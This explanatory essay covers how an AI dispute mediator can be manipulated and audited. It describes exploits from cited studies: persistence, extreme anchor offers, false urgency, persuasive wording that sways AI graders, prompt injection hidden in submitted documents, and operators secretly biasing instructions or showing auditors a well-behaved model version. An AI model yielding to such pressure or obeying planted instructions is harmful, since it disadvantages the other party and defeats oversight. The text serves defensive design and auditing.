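Most evidence on pressure comes from models that negotiate for one side. Yang and Nyarko cite a 2024 study by Johannes Schneider and colleagues in which people could easily exploit such models through adversarial prompts and persistence. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) summarizes other studies in which models made more cautious proposals than people, or reached deals more often. Yang and Nyarko think these weaknesses matter less for a mediator, because it never bargains. That is true of their system, which made one proposal, but Adri can make up to 15, and a party can explain each rejection, so Ben would have many chances to pressure it.

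An extreme opening offer may work too. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), models bargaining with each other judged the other side's preferences accurately, but their agreements depended heavily on the opening offers. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), which is closer to mediation, a model helped groups of people divide money between charities. The model did not significantly increase consensus, but it changed where the money went, mainly by repeating unusual proposals and writing them up formally. If the mediator has a similar tendency, Ben could exploit it by suggesting 4,000 early and letting the mediator put it in the summary.

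False urgency can also sway a model. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 changed its financial recommendations after reading made-up endorsements and claims that time was short. They trained smaller models to make the same decision with and without the manipulative material, which raised accuracy by up to 29 percentage points. The method doesn't transfer neatly to mediation because their agent could treat its only client's information as authorized. A mediator has two clients and can't decide in advance to trust only one.

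Persuasive wording can change an AI's judgment even when the facts stay the same. In *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), models marking maths answers gave higher scores when persuasive language was added, and the effect remained when they compared two answers side by side. The most robust model, GPT-4o, still gave scores up to 4.2 percent higher.

An operator can limit the effect of persistence with a rule that the mediator changes a proposal only in response to a new fact, a new term or a changed offer, and records which one prompted the change. If Ben asks for 7,000 eleven times, the eleventh request counts no more than the first. It also helps to give both parties the same number of chances to comment and the same time to reply, and to prevent either from rehearsing on the live system. Otherwise, a landlord who uses the mediator repeatedly could learn which phrases work and use them against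 the next tenant. Even with equal access, Ben's lawyer will still write more persuasive messages than Ana.

### Text that poses as an instruction

A language model receives its operator's instructions and the parties' documents as one stream of text, so it can treat part of a document as a command. Security researchers call the deliberate use of this weakness prompt injection. It has already appeared in bargaining between machines, and *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), a report on a large competition for AI negotiators, discusses it as a tactic specific to AI. Filters offer limited protection. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) tested them on contracts with hidden instructions, and they reliably caught only the crudest kind.

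An AI mediator should treat whatever a party submits as evidence of what that party claims, never as an instruction. To help enforce this, the operator can handle documents like interview notes, having one model enter their contents in a fixed form and passing only that form to the drafting model. A space for "latest payment date" leaves little room for a command, but the date entered there may still be false, and the model that fills in the form can still be fooled.

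*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) addresses the same problem with applicants for funding. It proposes converting each submission to a standard form, which removes some of the places where instructions can be hidden, and counting any attempt to instruct the model as part of the evaluation. A mediation service could likewise stop the process if it catches a party trying this. A person should look at the document first, because Ana might have pasted in a template from the internet without reading all of it.

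### When the operator takes sides

An operator allied with a landlord can bias the mediator without any of these tricks, because it writes the model's instructions. It can have the model start from the landlord's figure, give tenants only a day to answer, or ask few questions about any plan that keeps a tenant in the flat. The tenant would see only a courteous mediator. Knowing who pays for the service would give her reason to suspect bias, but no way to confirm it.

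Outsiders therefore need to be able to inspect the set-up. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), on the use of language models in contract disputes, argues that whoever relies on a model's answer should disclose how the model was deployed, including whether it had access to the web or to earlier chats. It also proposes that judges punish secret steering of a model much as they would punish bribing an expert. If operators object that publishing their instructions would help people game them, an auditor could read the instructions in confidence. The auditor could also choose past cases from the logs without telling the operator in advance, and would have to confirm that the tested model is the one parties use, since an operator could keep a well-behaved version for inspections.

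The parties can do some checking themselves. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) concludes from criticism of the Habermas Machine that people must be able to trace, contest and reshape how a system represents what they said. Ana should at least be able to see and correct the mediator's summary of her own position. Showing her Ben's summary would expose his secrets, so only an auditor can compare the two.

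An auditor should also try to manipulate the mediator. The auditor could run it on 100 past cases twice, once with a simulated buyer who reports his limit honestly and once with one who understates it by 2,000. Under the midpoint rule, the lie would save the buyer 1,000 whenever there was still a deal. With a language model, the auditor would have to measure the saving. The auditor could repeat the test with a lying seller, an invented deadline, a buyer who asks for the same price eleven times, and a document containing a planted instruction.

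But a mediator can pass such tests for a bad reason. Suttle and Lillis point out that an AI judge may seem hard to persuade because it can't tell a strong argument from a weak one and chooses more or less at random. The auditor should therefore include some cases where a party is telling the truth. If Ana produces a receipt for a new gearbox, the mediator ought to take it into account.
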